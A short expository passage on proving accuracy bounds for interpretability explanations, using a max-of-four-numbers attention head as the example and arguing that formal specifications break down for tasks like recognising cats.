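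A loose bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Better handling of sums raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, although neither the models nor the explanation had changed. Someone had to discover that explanation, which is that the head puts most weight on the largest number and copies it, before the proof could begin. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights. A proven circuit leaves even more to do, since it identifies which neurons are enough but not what they compute.

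An accuracy bound of this kind also requires a formal definition of the right answer. The largest of four numbers can be defined formally, but nobody can write a formula that identifies images of cats. Researchers could use a labelled dataset as the definition, but then they could measure the classifier's accuracy by running it on every image in the dataset, without needing a proof.
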